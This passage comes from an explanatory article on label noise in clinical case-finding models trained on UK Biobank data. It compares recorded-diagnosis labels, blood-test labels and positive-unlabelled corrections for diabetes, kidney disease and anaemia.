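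Removing features sometimes helped. For diabetes, logistic regression trained on recorded labels found 14.3 cases per 1,000 with all the features, 15.7 without the codes, and 17.6 when the researchers also removed the use of health care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem allows for such a gain when a feature relates differently to the record than to the disease. For anaemia, however, the same removals lowered the yield from 59.7 to 48.8.

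### Who was selected for testing

Changing the label also changed which people the models selected. For diabetes, the boosting model selected 26% of non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis when trained on recorded labels, and 74% when trained on measurements. The share of this group's cases that it found rose from 32% to 89%, while the share among white participants stayed at 18%, so all of the improvement for diabetes came from non-white participants.

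This partly reflects a real difference in how common undiagnosed diabetes is. Among people without a recorded diagnosis, 2.6% of non-white participants had a diabetes-range value, compared with 0.7% of white participants. *Ethnic differences in prevalence of actionable HbA1c levels in UK Biobank* had earlier found undiagnosed diabetes in 3.6% of South Asian and 3.0% of Black participants. But of the non-white participants whom the new model selected, 3.1% had diabetes-range values, little more than the 2.6% in the group as a whole. The model mostly learned to select non-white participants for testing, and did little to identify those at highest risk.

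HbA1c may also be higher in South Asian and Black people than in other people with the same blood sugar. If so, the measured label also has feature-dependent error, and some of the extra cases are people who don't have diabetes.

For anaemia, the measured label helped most among people under 55, where the share of cases found rose from 25% to 43%, and among men, where it rose from 12% to 23%. With the same kind of label, the kidney model found a larger share of cases among people aged 65 and over (64%, up from 41%) but a smaller share among those under 55 (4%, down from 12%), although that group had only 48 cases.

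### Testing a model against later diagnoses

Few developers have blood tests for everyone, so they often check instead whether people with high scores are diagnosed later. Jeong and colleagues evaluated the anaemia models against both blood tests and later diagnoses.

| Training label (boosting) | AUROC for low haemoglobin at enrolment | AUROC for a diagnosis within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.655 | 0.642 |
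| Combined | 0.678 | 0.648 |
| Incident, five years | 0.628 | 0.696 |
| Measured | 0.710 | 0.634 |

The model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at detecting anaemia at enrolment, and the best detector came last for later diagnoses. A team with only the second column would have chosen the wrong model for case finding. ("Worst" refers to the AUROC. Among the top 10%, the incident-label model found slightly more cases than the recorded-label one, 67.7 per 1,000 against 64.7.)

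The two tests largely concern different people. Only about 15% of the participants who got a first record of anaemia within five years of enrolment were anaemic when they enrolled, and most participants who were anaemic at enrolment got no record in those five years. Predicting who will become anaemic is a reasonable aim, but it differs from case finding, which looks for people who are already anaemic.

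Waiting for diagnoses worked much better for diabetes. The incident label gave as many cases as the measured one, and the two models had almost the same AUROC for diabetes at enrolment (0.677 and 0.680). Doctors record most diabetes within a few years, and many people who develop it later already have raised blood sugar. Kidney disease showed the same reversal as anaemia, but with smaller differences.

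### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

The alternative to measuring everyone is to correct for the missing diagnoses. *Positive-unlabelled learning* is a family of noise models for data in which a positive label is always right, but an absent label could be a negative or a missed positive. In the earlier notation, f(x) is zero, so q(x) = s(x)p(x).

The standard version, from *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008), assumes that the recording propensity s is the same for every true positive, or "selected completely at random". An ordinary model trained on the records estimates q(x), and dividing that estimate by s gives the true risk.

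The method estimates s by averaging the model's predictions over labelled examples held out from training. In an artificial dataset where 20% of positives had labels, the estimate was 19.3%. The estimate is right only if the features make it certain that those examples are positive. If the clinic is the only feature, the model predicts 6.75% for every patient at clinic B. The average over the recorded cases there is then also 6.75%, which would imply that every patient at B is ill.

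As Elkan and Noto point out, a constant correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so it cannot help to choose whom to test, even if s is correct.

A constant propensity is also implausible in medicine. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) lets the propensity vary with the features, and *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) describes a way to learn it from the data if it depends on only some of them. Letting the propensity vary brings back the problem of identifiability. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) explains that this problem is worse when correlated features drive both disease and recording. Age and contact with care are such features.

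### Correction compared with direct training

Jeong and colleagues could estimate a varying propensity without those assumptions because they had the blood tests. They counted a person as truly positive if they had either a recorded diagnosis or a blood test value in the disease range, which rules out false positives by definition. They then modelled which of these people had a recorded diagnosis.

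They then adapted Elkan and Noto's formula for people without a record:

probability that an unrecorded person is positive = (p(x) − q(x)) / (1 − q(x)), where p(x) = q(x)/s(x).

At clinic B this gives the same 8.8% as before. Dividing by the propensity alone gives 15%, which is the risk among all patients, including those with a diagnosis. In practice, for anaemia with logistic regression, dividing by the propensity alone raised the yield only from 56.8 to 59.2 cases per 1,000, while the full formula raised it to 74.1.

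The table compares the full correction with training directly on measurements. All of these models used the 115 features without codes.

| Model and label | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, recorded | 15.6 | 14.3 | 56.8 |
| Logistic, corrected | 18.2 | 16.9 | 74.1 |
| Logistic, measured | 20.5 | 17.2 | 73.3 |
| Boosting, recorded | 15.7 | 14.3 | 67.1 |
| Boosting, corrected | 16.1 | 16.6 | 80.7 |
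| Boosting, measured | 19.4 | 17.4 | 89.7 |
| Logistic, corrected, 10% measured | 16.4 | 15.2 | 61.6 |
| Logistic, measured, 10% measured | 16.8 | 14.2 | 66.1 |

When everyone had measurements, the correction clearly improved on the recorded labels in every case except diabetes with boosting. Direct training did better than the correction for diabetes with both logistic regression and boosting, and for anaemia with boosting. The two methods did not clearly differ for kidney disease with either model, or for anaemia with logistic regression.

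The last two rows show a more realistic case, in which the researchers used blood tests from a random 10% of the training participants. Direct training was better for anaemia, by 4.5 cases per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 7.5). There was no clear difference for diabetes or kidney disease, but that doesn't show the methods are equally good. For kidney disease, the interval runs from 0.4 fewer cases with the correction to 2.3 more, and a gain of 2.3 would be worthwhile on a yield of 14. The kidney sample contained only about 50 unrecorded cases, compared with about 375 for anaemia. The correction also uses everyone's recorded diagnoses, so it may help more when measured cases are this scarce.

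A logistic model trained on about 14,000 blood tests alone found more anaemia than one trained on the diagnoses of about 140,000 people (66.1 against 56.8 per 1,000), and roughly as much diabetes and kidney disease.

These results don't show that a correction works without measurements, because the correction took its propensities from the blood tests. A developer who has only the records would have to assume how the propensity varies, and could do much worse. The comparison with 10% of the tests also covers only logistic regression and one random sample for each training set. It leaves out methods that train on both kinds of label, such as Tjandra and Wiens's.

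### How far the blood tests can be trusted

A single blood test is not a diagnosis. UK Biobank measured some participants again in 2012 and 2013. Among those who had first tested in a disease range and still had no recorded diagnosis, 10 of 23 were still in the diabetes range, 43 of 61 in the kidney range and 117 of 452 in the anaemia range. These figures exclude people diagnosed in the meantime, who probably had the most persistent disease. Young and colleagues found that 88% of people with undiagnosed diabetes at enrolment eventually got a diagnosis and only 7% later had a result below the threshold. The single test is therefore fairly good evidence of diabetes but weaker evidence of lasting anaemia, where using the recorded label seemed to do the most harm.

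The comparison also favours the measured label because the same blood test supplies the labels for both training and evaluation. If HbA1c overstates diabetes in one ethnic group, a model trained on HbA1c will learn the error and score better because of it. Stricter thresholds reduce the effect of borderline results but would not remove this error. Testing for it would require a different measurement, such as fasting glucose.

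UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and less deprived than the general population, so the share of missing diagnoses may be higher elsewhere. *Risk factors for pre-diabetes and undiagnosed type 2 diabetes in England* (2024), a report by the UK's Office for National Statistics, used a representative survey to estimate that 30% of adults with type 2 diabetes were undiagnosed, compared with the 19% without a record in UK Biobank. The survey also included adults under 40, who are more likely to be undiagnosed if they have the disease, so the volunteers' better health may explain only part of the difference.

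It is also unclear whether finding more cases would help patients. In *Effect of population screening for type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular risk factors*, Simmons, Griffin and colleagues (2017) compared 153,107 Danish adults whose doctors took part in a screening programme with almost 1.8 million others. After a median of 9.5 years, the two groups had nearly the same rates of death (hazard ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.02), heart disease and stroke. Only 18% of those in the programme attended a test, so the study could easily have missed a benefit to the few people diagnosed through screening. For kidney disease, Stewart and colleagues cite lower death rates among patients with a diagnosis code than among those without one, but the two groups may differ in other ways. To test whether finding more cases helps, a trial would have to give doctors the results of the extra tests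 and follow the patients.
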